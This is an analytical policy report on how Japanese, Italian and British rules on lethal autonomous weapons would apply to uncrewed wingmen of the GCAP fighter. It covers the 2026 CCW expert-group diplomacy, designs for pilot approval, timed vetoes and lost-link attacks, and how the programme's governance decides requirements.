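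### The case for each position

Italy has a good precedent in the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. The parties agreed to it before armies had bought the weapons in any number, so soldiers and manufacturers gave up very little. Italy likewise wants rules on autonomous weapons before the technology matures. Once air forces have bought hundreds of uncrewed wingmen and trained their pilots to depend on them, they will find it much harder to accept a limit on what the wingmen may attack. A protocol would also bind future governments, which matters for an aircraft that will fly for decades.

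In its 2024 paper, Japan asked for effective rules but did not say that rules must be legally binding to be effective. Its argument depends on which states take part. China, Russia and North Korea are close neighbours, and a treaty that those states rejected would restrain Japanese aircraft but not the aircraft that Japan might have to fight. In September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, Japan praised the convention for including "major players" and called for rules that can win consensus, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

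But this gives the least willing state the most influence. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions on these weapons, and that states should decide for themselves how to control them. Rules loose enough for Russia to accept may not restrain anyone. Japan could answer that Russia would find a non-binding text easier to accept than a treaty, and that even weak agreed wording gives diplomats a standard to hold Russia to.

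Britain bases its case on the view that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. On that view, a treaty would be either too general to add anything to IHL or too specific to suit every weapon. A ministry can revise guidance in months, whereas changing a protocol requires another round of negotiation and ratification. At the September meeting, Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not ask for treaty negotiations.

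States could answer this objection fairly well by putting the general duties into a treaty and the details, such as how long a weapon may search without supervision, into guidance that experts update. Switzerland said in September that it was open to such a combination. This would address Britain's worry about rigid rules, but not Japan's worry that rivals would not join.

### Draft articles, a joint statement and the votes in New York

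In 2023 Japan and Britain joined the United States and several other allies in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. Italy did not sponsor them. The articles would forbid states to design such weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that is always excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no commander would be responsible. The sponsors also proposed precautions for other autonomous weapons, such as limits on targets, time and area.

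Italy would reject little in these articles, since it too wants to ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the others. The sponsors drew their prohibitions from existing law, and governments could put such articles into either a treaty or a political declaration. Italy's absence from the sponsors is therefore better evidence that it works with different diplomatic partners than that it disagrees about which weapons are acceptable.

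The choice between a treaty and guidance became more pressing in September 2025, when Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries. They called the GGE's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin negotiating within the CCW. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the Group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Italy needed such negotiations to get its protocol. Neither Japan nor Britain asked for them even a year later, when both spoke at the preparatory meeting.

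The partners differ less in their votes at the UN General Assembly. All three supported its 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons, which expressed concern and set up consultations but committed no state to a treaty. The resolution of 29 October 2026 went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 states voted for it in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, while five voted against and nine abstained.

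The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Løvold does not name the states that abstained, but none of the GCAP partners voted no, so Britain and Japan at least did not follow the United States, their co-sponsor on the draft articles. Even a vote in favour would not have committed a government to a treaty, because "instrument" can also mean guidelines. Diplomats find the word useful for this reason, and it appears in almost every text the three governments have accepted.

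### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report's main product is a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, covering the characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL and related prohibitions, human control, risk reduction over a weapon's life, and responsibility. France said the report confirmed the division between prohibited and regulated weapons. Italy has therefore obtained the structure it wanted, but not in a legally binding form.

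Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk! reproduces, characterises a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The opening sentence of the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* did not mention loss of life. Italy had argued for a lethality test like the one in paragraph 25.

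The words "capable of" may still cover the automatic defences that Italy wanted to leave out. According to the United Nations transcript, the Group considered proposals to judge a system by its purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A ship's gun meant only to stop incoming missiles might therefore be covered if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

The characterisation is also wider than the one Japan wanted in 2019, which might have left out weapons built to destroy radars. A wingman that could find and attack a radar without an operator would now count as a LAWS if the attack could kill the radar's crew. The rest of the elements would then apply to the wingman, but being a LAWS would not in itself make it unlawful.

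The elements require "control and human judgement" in attacks to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The Group kept this word order, which Italy had reluctantly accepted a few days earlier, although Human Rights Watch had urged the Group to attach "human" to control as well. When Italy summed up the result a week later, it still referred to "human judgment and control" and added that people could exercise it "directly or indirectly".

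The clause can accommodate all three national policies because it allows both for a pilot who approves each target and for a commander who only sets limits before launch. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its view that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. This is only Türkiye's interpretation, but it is close to what British policy already allows.

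The prohibitions have more substance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) drew attention to paragraph 32 of the July draft, which prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. On the last day, Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs that still contained the word "must". A commander who did not know which radars a wingman would recognise, or how far from the target its missiles would cause damage, would have trouble complying with the prohibition even with a pilot supervising.

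Several of the more practical measures did not survive. France named four subjects that the report leaves for later:

- legal reviews of weapons after modification;
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters;
- the technical requirements for testing and evaluation;
- the practical arrangements for accountability.

Italy had supported the first two in March. The elements omit reviews, which matters for an aircraft whose behaviour will change with each software release. The elements alone would not require any government to repeat its legal review after an update, although Additional Protocol I may well do so.

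Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the Group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The United States, which opposes a treaty, praised the report's paragraphs on human judgement as a critical advance. It could probably do so because the report does not settle whether the elements will become law.

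### The mandate agreed in November

The Review Conference had to decide what to do with the elements. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the conference, proposed in October that states negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions wanted to finish in 2027. The German Bundestag's research service judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia were opposed, in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), which it completed ten days before the conference opened.

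That forecast was correct. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to talk informally, according to Politico and NPR reports cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

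Under the compromise, the Group of Governmental Experts will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the decision does not mention a binding instrument and leaves the experts to recommend whether it should have legal force. This is a modest advance on the previous mandate, which asked the Group only for elements of an instrument. But the Group works by consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty in November can presumably block a recommendation for one in 2028.

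Two anonymous EU diplomats told Politico that Britain and Japan had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Türkiye and Israel. Their account is not conclusive, given their anonymity and the possibility that their governments wanted stronger rules. But it fits what Britain and Japan had said in September, when both asked for the work to continue without asking for a treaty. The two may have had different reasons for resisting, since Japan worries that some states would not join a treaty, while Britain is concerned about its contents.

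Italy was not on the diplomats' list, but its September statement was milder than its earlier calls for a protocol. It admitted that it had begun the process with "a higher level of ambition" and asked the conference for "an agreed approach" to governing these weapons. At the same meeting, Austria, South Africa and Switzerland explicitly asked for negotiations. Italy mentioned negotiating a future instrument but did not ask for this, which suggests that it still prefers a protocol but was not prepared to lead the campaign for one.

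Other governments also moved towards compromise. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany, which hopes to join GCAP, supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. If Germany became a full partner, it would be the programme's fourth government, one that agreed with Italy about human control but had been willing to accept something weaker than a treaty. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

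### What a protocol would change for the aircraft

Much of a protocol based on the September elements would repeat IHL, which already binds all three governments, and it would not forbid weapons that GCAP's engineers may now design. In practice, it would differ from agreed guidance in enforcement, in how easily a later government could loosen the rules, and in what happens if only some of the partners join.

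When Britain joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, Parliament made it a crime to develop, produce or use these weapons, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. If a protocol banned some autonomous weapons and Parliament treated it the same way, a British manager who knowingly approved a forbidden firing mode could be prosecuted. If the text were non-binding, the manager would risk, at worst, losing a contract or a job.

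Even so, the effect on companies would depend on what states wrote into the protocol. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, written for the Dutch research institute HCSS, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found that the September report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous weapons. They recommended continuous legal review of weapons that manufacturers have materially modified, and stronger technical standards. Without such additions, a binding version of the elements would leave it mostly to the three defence ministries to instruct Edgewing.

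A protocol would be harder to abandon than a policy. Japan's defence ministry can revise Requirement A-2, and Britain's is already preparing to update its policy on responsible AI. A state must give a year's notice to leave a CCW protocol, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This would stop a government from dropping its limits in the first week of a conflict, when pilots might most want to let the wingmen fire freely.

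A binding treaty offers real protection, but governments can leave it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and in the same year Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty on anti-personnel mines. All cited the threat from Russia. Japan or Britain might do the same in similar circumstances, though either government would have to announce its decision some time before leaving.

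A treaty that only some of the three governments joined would cause the most trouble for a shared aircraft. Suppose Italy accepted a protocol that banned weapons from extending their own search area, and Britain and Japan did not. The Royal Air Force might want a wingman that could move on to the next bay if it found no radars in the first. Italy could ask for a version of the software without that function, though this would require extra testing. But if the protocol also banned the manufacture and transfer of such weapons, Italy would have to determine whether Leonardo could work on the British version at all.

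The treaty on cluster munitions, which all three partners have joined, lets its members take part in operations with allies that still use these weapons. Negotiators could include a comparable clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Italy would have a strong interest in one. The clause would have to cover joint development as well as joint operations, because the partners are building the aircraft together.

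A non-binding text would avoid these legal complications, since each partner could apply it in its own way. But Italy would then have no legal grounds to object if Britain or Japan interpreted the text more loosely than Italy did and asked Edgewing to build to that interpretation. Italy could object only within the programme, where it would have to weigh the objection against cost, delay and its other requests.

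A treaty would also take longer than agreed guidance. The CCW's last protocol, adopted in November 2003, took three years to come into force. If the parties adopted one on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it as quickly, it would take effect late in 2031. The GCAP partners placed their main development contract in July 2026, and Japan wants the results of its research on AI for wingmen by March 2029, so engineers will probably have settled much of the weapons software before any protocol could bind the three governments. The governments could write the September elements into the programme's requirements now, since all three have already accepted them.

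## Which engagement designs each government's rule would allow

Japan, Italy and Britain all allow some autonomy in weapons, so any conflict between their rules will be over particular designs. Suppose that in 2036, during a war, a GCAP fighter and one uncrewed wingman are patrolling over open sea as crewed enemy fighters approach. The wingman carries air-to-air missiles, and its software can find, identify and fire at the enemy aircraft. Civil airliners sometimes cross the same airspace, so a wrong identification could kill several hundred people.

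The designers could divide the decision to fire between the pilot and the software in five ways:

- Single-shot approval: the wingman fires only at an aircraft that the pilot has approved.
- Group approval: the pilot approves an attack on a described group of aircraft within a set area and time, and the software chooses among them.
- Timed veto: the wingman announces each attack and fires unless the pilot objects within a few seconds.
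- Lost-link attack: the wingman goes on attacking within preset limits after losing contact with the pilot.
- Self-set limits: the software may alter the limits of its own mission.

In May 2025 the GGE's chair circulated a paper on a similar problem. Reaching Critical Will lists it as a background paper on human judgement and control and the critical functions of LAWS. In a response the following week, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that the chair had asked whether people need direct control of a weapon or whether indirect control, exercised before the weapon selects a target, would be enough. Human Rights Watch understood the paper to count a "kill switch" as direct control and preset limits as indirect control, but complained that the meaning of both terms was unclear.

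Under that scheme, a timed veto gives the pilot direct control, while a lost-link attack relies on indirect control alone. Direct control does not make the veto safer, because a pilot with one second to object controls very little, while a commander who has studied an empty stretch of sea for an hour may control a good deal. The chair's paper partly recognised this problem, noting that the value of preset limits depends on their quality.

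Of the three governments, only Italy seems to have taken an official position on any of these designs, and only on self-set limits. The other verdicts below are therefore interpretations of the governments' general wording.

### Approving one aircraft or several

Single-shot approval should satisfy all three governments. A pilot judges every target, so the wingman does not operate completely without human involvement and meets Japan's Requirement A-2. The Japan Times reported that the guideline containing A-2 was likely to cover uncrewed combat-support drones. For Italy, the wingman is not a LAWS, because the software cannot complete an attack without a person. Britain is unlikely to require closer human involvement than this.

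However, the approval has to be more than a reflex. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argued that a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. The July 2024 draft by the GGE on LAWS covered this case by including weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) welcomed the clause as a guard against loopholes, but the GGE's December 2025 draft omitted it.

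Without that clause, a pilot who approved every proposal in half a second might keep the wingman outside Italy's definition. Italy could then object only under the general law of armed conflict. Japan and Britain could object more easily, because both consider whether the human involvement is appropriate.

Group approval requires more interpretation because a pilot can define a group in two ways. The pilot might mark four fighters flying together on a display and let the software decide which missile goes to which. Or the pilot might approve attacks on any fighter of one type inside a box 40 kilometres wide for the next ten minutes. In the United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair distinguished between a specific group and a class of targets. Under that distinction, a wingman limited to attacking marked groups is not a LAWS, but one that selects its targets by type is.

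Italy would regulate hunting by type if the weapon could comply with IHL, but lawyers disagree about whether it could. IHL prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, reported a dispute over whether a whole class of targets can count as a specific objective. If it cannot, hunting by type is unlawful, and Italy would have to ban a wingman that could attack only in this way. Italy does not appear to have taken a side in the dispute.

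Italy's definition requires the software to identify targets by itself, as well as select and engage them. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people do part of the identification before launch. They choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile that the software will look for and decide how close a match must be. Read literally, Italy's definition would then cover no weapon, because none would identify targets entirely by itself. The December 2025 draft avoids that result, because a weapon remains a LAWS even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) avoids it by requiring only that a weapon select and engage targets without further human intervention.

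The partners differed over the exclusion for specific groups when the GGE discussed it on 1 September 2026. Britain wanted it to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Japan thought this relevant but preferred to mention the timing of the attack, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Italy had endorsed the exclusion without either condition.

A pilot who marks four fighters and orders an immediate attack would probably meet all these conditions. If the wingman reached the same four fighters two hours later, it might count as a LAWS under Britain's wording but not under the version Italy endorsed. The disagreement affects which weapons a future instrument would regulate but is unlikely to stop the partners from building this design. Approval limited to a small area and a few minutes involves enough judgement to satisfy A-2 on most readings,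 and Britain already accepts such limits.

### When a veto becomes nominal

Whether a timed veto works depends on how long the pilot really has. The time for judgement, $T$, is what remains after the radio link and the pilot's own reactions have used their share:

$$T = \frac{d}{v} - 2L - r$$

$d$ is the distance the two aircraft close between the wingman's announcement and its shot, and $v$ is their closing speed. $L$ is the one-way delay on the radio link, which counts twice because the announcement has to reach the pilot and the objection has to travel back. $r$ is the time the pilot needs to notice the alert, look at it and press a button.

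These figures are assumed for simple arithmetic and do not describe the real aircraft. The wingman and an enemy fighter fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, so they close at 0.6 kilometres per second. The wingman fires at a range of 45 kilometres. The link delays each message by half a second when it is working well and by two seconds under jamming. The pilot needs three seconds to notice and respond.

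| Range at which the wingman announces the attack | Time until it fires | Time to judge, good link | Time to judge, jammed link | Time per aircraft if it announces four attacks at once, good link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 25 s | 21 s | 18 s | 5.3 s |
| 51 km | 10 s | 6 s | 3 s | 1.5 s |
| 48 km | 5 s | 1 s | None: the objection arrives 2 s late | 0.3 s |

A veto is nominal when this time is shorter than the quickest check that could change the pilot's mind. Suppose the pilot needs five seconds to compare the software's identification with a map of airline routes and any civil transponder signal. The veto then works for a single aircraft announced at 60 kilometres, with or without jamming. At 51 kilometres it works only if the link is good, and at 48 kilometres it never works. If four aircraft are announced at once at 60 kilometres, the pilot has just enough time on a good link but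 only 4.5 seconds per aircraft under jamming.

If both aircraft flew 50% faster, the six seconds available at 51 kilometres would fall to less than three. Even on a good link, the delays would use up the whole window for objections if the designers fixed it at four seconds.

The three seconds allowed for reacting may be too short. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control of an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but averages for different test conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. A pilot who is also dodging a missile could easily be slower than the average driver.

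Supervisors may also stop checking when a machine is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task that required them to track a target while watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to important readings and was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert them, these students missed about 41 per cent of the events, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their gauges showed that it was wrong.

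Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions closer to the pilot's in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one of the images had been marked and decide whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other, which made them considerably less accurate.

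The participants in these two studies were not trained pilots, and neither study compared short deadlines with long ones, so the five-second threshold remains an assumption. The results do suggest that extra seconds help only if the pilot uses them to check something other than the software's assessment. The defence ministries could replace the assumed threshold with a measured one by giving pilots false announcements in a simulator and varying how long they have to object.

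A more pessimistic argument, published on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2018), is that people may be unable to exercise meaningful control over such weapons at all, given the limits of human cognition, the basis on which algorithms reach decisions and the short time in which machines act. The timing example supports this argument for attacks announced at 48 kilometres but not for a single attack announced at 60 kilometres.

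A timed veto and single-shot approval give the pilot the same number of seconds. If a distracted pilot does nothing, the aircraft misses a chance to fire under single-shot approval, but under a veto the attack goes ahead, perhaps on an airliner. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the pilot abort the missile in flight, which would require a working link to the missile. A missile that averages one kilometre per second would need about 35 seconds to meet a fighter approaching from 45 kilometres away, much longer than most of the windows in the table.

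A veto probably satisfies all three governments if the pilot has enough time to use it. Japan's A-2 requires a design that lets human judgement intervene, and a veto lets the pilot do so. Britain accepts real-time supervision. Italy would treat the wingman as a regulated LAWS, since the software performs all three critical functions whenever the pilot does not veto.

A nominal veto is harder to defend. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that human control has to prevent violations of international humanitarian law, help establish accountability and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. One second to object does not let a pilot prevent violations or make the decision, though investigators could still blame the pilot. Reviewers should therefore ignore such a veto and ask whether the mission's preset limits would be acceptable without it. They have to ask the same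 about a wingman that has lost its link.

### Attacking after the link has failed

Suppose the wingman has permission to attack one type of fighter inside a box 100 kilometres wide for ten minutes, even if its link fails. Planners have checked that no airliner is inside the box or within 50 kilometres of its edge. An airliner just beyond the checked area, flying at 250 metres per second, could enter the box after 200 seconds. For the remaining 400 seconds, its passengers would depend entirely on the software to recognise the aircraft as civilian. A three-minute limit would remove this danger without any improvement in the software.

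Human Rights Watch argued in its response to the chair that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, not long before it, partly because the person using the weapon has to judge whether the civilian harm in that specific attack would be excessive. The airliner example shows how an earlier judgement can become invalid, but also that planners can sometimes calculate how long it will remain valid. This is easier over the sea than over a city, where a bus may turn into the target's street within seconds. ICRC (2019) similarly concluded that more direct human control is needed as the surroundings and the task become more complex.

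Human Rights Watch distrusts the argument that a weapon is acceptable because it will be used away from civilians. Supporters of cluster munitions often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. An air force might likewise buy a wingman for use over the open sea and later send it over a port. Software that disables the lost-link mode near land would reduce this risk, but it could later be changed.

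Britain would probably allow the wingman to attack without a link over open sea, because it accepts that preset limits alone can be enough. It could refuse this over a port. Italy would treat the wingman as a LAWS and regulate it if a commander could determine in advance that its attacks would comply with IHL. Italy also wants a means of deactivating such weapons. Nobody could deactivate them manually without a link, so the wingman would have to make its own missiles safe when the time limit expired.

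Japan's rule is the one whose application to this design is least certain. A commander chose the box, the type of aircraft and the time limit, so the wingman does not operate *completely* without human involvement. But reviewers also ask whether the design ensures that the weapon operates within a responsible chain of command, and a wingman that nobody can contact may not meet that requirement. Japan's Ministry of Defense says it will consider revising A-2 if international discussions produce ideas that Japan thinks it should adopt. The GGE has now accepted both direct and indirect control, so reviewers who wanted to approve this design could ask for such a revision.

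Germany, which hopes to join GCAP, probably would not object. On 1 September 2026 it supported an Irish proposal that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement, but it wanted to remove the words "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Germany feared that readers would think the words required constant control or oversight, which IHL does not require. Without those words, a commander could arguably act on a judgement by setting good limits before the link failed.

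### Letting software change its own limits

Letting a wingman change its own limits weakens the case for allowing it to attack after losing its link. Suppose the wingman finds nothing in its search box and extends the search by 30 kilometres. The commander judged that attacks inside the original box would be lawful, but nobody has made that judgement about the extra area, so the wingman would be firing there without it. Czechia made a similar distinction in Geneva, saying that technical systems may recognise and classify objects but that people must make the legal assessment and decide to use the weapon in a particular setting.

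Italy's official position on this design is that people should intervene before a weapon makes significant changes to its mission parameters, whether or not the weapon has lost its link. On 1 September, the GGE's chair went further and proposed dropping a phrase that would have limited this measure to weapons active in operations. Germany agreed that a person should make or authorise any substantial change, whenever it occurs.

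The draft measure depends heavily on the word "significantly". A wingman might extend the side of its box ten times, by 5 per cent each time, and few people would call any one of those changes significant. Together, they would lengthen a 100-kilometre side to about 163 kilometres and more than double the area of the box. New Zealand suggested replacing "substantially" with "materially" in the September text to catch smaller changes that still have an effect. For a wingman, it would be safer to measure every change against the limits the commander originally approved.

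The measure may also cover some changes that protect civilians. If the wingman detected an airliner and halved its attack area, it would be significantly modifying a mission parameter. Italy presumably does not want to prevent this, because its stated concern is unintended engagements. An exception for changes that only tighten the limits would be easy to write and test.

A-2 does not mention mission parameters. But if software can remove the limits through which a commander exercised judgement, the wingman should fail the test of whether the level of human judgement is appropriate. Britain would probably refuse it too, because preset limits count as human involvement only while they constrain the weapon. The wingman might still satisfy the narrowest reading of Japan's promise, since a person launched it.

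Designers could avoid most of these problems by giving the wingman an outer boundary that it cannot change and letting it choose smaller search areas inside that boundary. The commander would then have to judge the whole outer area before launch. This design is a lost-link attack over a larger area, and the three governments should assess it the same way.

### Shooting at missiles and empty drones

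A rule about lethal weapons is still relevant when the wingman attacks an uncrewed aircraft, even though destroying it may kill no one. The GGE characterises a LAWS by what it is capable of doing, and the wingman's missiles can also kill the pilot of a crewed aircraft, so aiming one at an empty drone does not change the classification. A small interceptor that could only hit other missiles would be easier to classify as non-lethal.

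Japan has moved towards this view. In 2019 it suggested limiting international rules to weapons designed to kill people directly. On 1 September 2026 it supported adding the words "with lethal force" to the GGE's characterisation, but on the understanding that the words would not limit the characterisation to weapons whose use results in loss of life. It said Britain had explained the words the same way.

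A-2 also refers to lethal force, and Japanese reviewers could reasonably read it the same way. Even a wingman they considered non-lethal would have to go through the legal and policy review, because the first question is whether the AI affects a function with destructive capability. The ministry clearly expects uncrewed targets, since a diagram in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025) mentions the destruction of enemy uncrewed ground vehicles.

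Italy also applies a lethality test, but it has left open whether automatic defences should be excluded. Britain's rule applies more clearly than the other two because it covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets, whether or not those targets are people. It therefore applies to the most weapons, although its standard is the most flexible of the three.

Despite this wide scope, Britain need not require a pilot's approval for every interceptor. Suppose a fighter detects a missile 13 kilometres away, approaching at 1.3 kilometres per second. The missile will hit in ten seconds. If the interceptor has to launch four seconds before impact, the pilot has six seconds to approve it. Reacting takes three of those, which leaves three seconds to decide, or 1.5 seconds each if there are two missiles. An automatic response would probably suit the context, and A-2 should not prevent it, since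 the pilot can decide when to switch the system on.

iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, told the GGE that design and continued supervision could provide meaningful human control over a weapon that fires at incoming munitions. It said that a counter-attack on whoever fired them requires someone to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement first. The GCAP fighter could therefore launch interceptors automatically, while its wingman waited for the pilot before attacking the aircraft that fired the missile.

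### Where the three rules lead to different results

The table shows how the three rules would apply to attacks on crewed aircraft over open sea. An asterisk marks a verdict based on an interpretation of a government's general wording. Only the verdict on self-set limits under Italy's rule comes from an official statement about the same behaviour.

| Design | Japan | Italy | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
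| Single-shot approval | Allowed*: a person judges each target | Allowed*: outside the definition of LAWS, because the software cannot attack without a person | Allowed*: the pilot is closely involved, if there is time to judge |
| Group approval | Allowed*: the pilot's judgement covers a small area and a short time | Allowed*: a marked group is outside the definition; hunting by type is regulated if lawful | Allowed*: the pilot sets limits and can supervise |
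| Timed veto with enough time | Allowed*: human judgement can intervene | Allowed but regulated*: the software performs all three functions if the pilot stays silent | Allowed*: the pilot supervises in real time |
| Nominal veto | Uncertain*: the pilot is involved but may have no chance to judge | Allowed but regulated*, if the preset limits ensure compliance with IHL | Allowed only if the preset limits would be enough alone* |
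| Lost-link attack | Uncertain*: a commander set the limits, but the design may not ensure a working chain of command | Allowed but regulated*, if a commander can judge compliance in advance and the weapon deactivates itself | Probably allowed*, if the limits suit the context |
| Self-set limits | Probably refused*: the software can remove the limits that a commander judged appropriate | Refused for significant changes unless a person intervenes | Probably refused*: limits that do not bind the weapon are not human involvement |

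All three governments would accept a wingman that waits for the pilot to approve each target aircraft or small group of targets. They would also accept one that attacks unless the pilot vetoes it, provided the pilot has time to check first. All three would probably refuse a wingman that could extend its mission without a fixed outer boundary. Italy treats some of these designs differently, but this affects how it would regulate them more than whether it would build them.

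The lost-link attack and the nominal veto, which is nearly equivalent, are the designs most likely to divide the partners. Britain and Italy can accept control through limits set in advance, but Japan might not. If Japanese reviewers took the word "completely" literally, Japan could accept such control too. If they insisted on a chain of command that still works during the attack, Japan would have to refuse a design that its partners could allow.

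The partners could avoid the disagreement by disabling the wingman's missiles whenever its radio link fails. That would satisfy all three rules, but an enemy could then disarm the wingman by jamming the link.

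## Who decides how the GCAP aircraft releases weapons

Japan, Italy and Britain will share the GCAP fighter, but each will probably have its own uncrewed wingmen, which raise harder questions about human control. The three countries may therefore never have to agree on what a wingman does after losing its link. A treaty sets out how their governments run the programme together, but the voting rules are left to a separate agreement that does not appear to be public.

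### What the treaty settles

Ministers signed the treaty in Tokyo on 14 December 2023, and all three countries ratified it in 2024. The treaty, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), creates GIGO, which consists of a Steering Committee and the GCAP Agency. The committee, on which each country has the same number of representatives, gives direction and elects the agency's chief executive. The agency manages the work from the first design phase to the disposal of the aircraft.

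| Decision | Rule in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Creating a subordinate committee, or opening negotiations with a possible new partner | Unanimity in the Steering Committee |
| Admitting a new partner, amending the treaty or dissolving GIGO | Consent of all three governments |
| Other Steering Committee decisions, including those on requirements | Left to a "further arrangement" between the governments |
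| Exports by one partner to an outside country | The others give support "to the maximum extent possible", and all three consult if one has concerns |
| Disputes over the treaty's meaning | Consultation |
| Withdrawal | Consultation, then normally 12 months' notice |

The treaty expressly requires unanimity for a few matters, which may imply that a majority can decide the rest, but the further arrangement could still require all three countries to agree on everything. Marrone (2025), in *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK*, a study from the Italian research institute IAI, reports that the programme is meant to rest on a "responsibility to agree". This suggests that the partners expect to negotiate until nobody objects. If so, Japan could refuse to accept a firing mode it disliked, just as Britain could oppose a rule forbidding that mode.

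The partners also want each air force to be free to use and alter its own aircraft, principles they call freedom of action and freedom of modification. Marrone describes freedom of modification as a country's ability to adapt the aircraft to its own needs, when and where it chooses. Italy wants this partly because of its experience with the F-35, an American fighter that all three countries fly. The Americans shared little of the F-35's technology and supplied some parts as "black boxes" that Italian engineers could not open.

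The treaty's preamble mentions freedom of action, but no article gives a partner the right to modify the aircraft or determines who owns the intellectual property. In its reply to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), the British government said that joint teams would develop joint intellectual property, and that this would support each country's freedom to modify the aircraft. In practice, that freedom depends on access to source code, because an air force that cannot read the code of its weapons software has to ask someone else to change it. The partners do not seem to have published which of them may read which parts of the code.

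### How a requirement becomes software

GIGO is the customer and Edgewing is the supplier. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement (JAIEC) each own a third of Edgewing. According to Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026), the company is accountable for designing and developing the aircraft and will remain its design authority throughout its life. A design authority is responsible for the soundness of a design and must approve changes to it, so Edgewing will still have a say over the weapons software long after the first aircraft enters service.

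Suppose Japan wants the fighter to send a wingman a firing command only if the pilot has approved the target within the past 30 seconds. Japan's representatives would propose this to the Steering Committee. If the committee accepted it, the Agency would turn it into technical requirements and put them into a contract with Edgewing. Edgewing would then design the function, probably with Leonardo, Mitsubishi Electric and the Italian company ELT Group, the consortium building the aircraft's sensors and communications. If the engineers could not meet the requirement, the Agency would take a proposed solution back to the committee.

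If Britain and Italy refused, Japan could ask for the 30-second rule in its own aircraft alone. Under Article 12 of the treaty, the Agency places contracts for joint requirements and, on request, for requirements that only one or two countries want. Britain and Italy could also use the article to order a function that Japan did not want.

The partners still have time to write such a rule into the shared design. The Agency awarded Edgewing a first contract, worth £686 million, in April 2026 and the £4.6 billion contract on 3 July. The UK government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract* describes the second contract as advancing the next stage of design by "establishing its key requirements" and testing. Later in July, executives said at the Farnborough air show that the programme was still in its concept phase, according to Breaking Defense's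 *What we learned about GCAP at the Farnborough Airshow* (2026).

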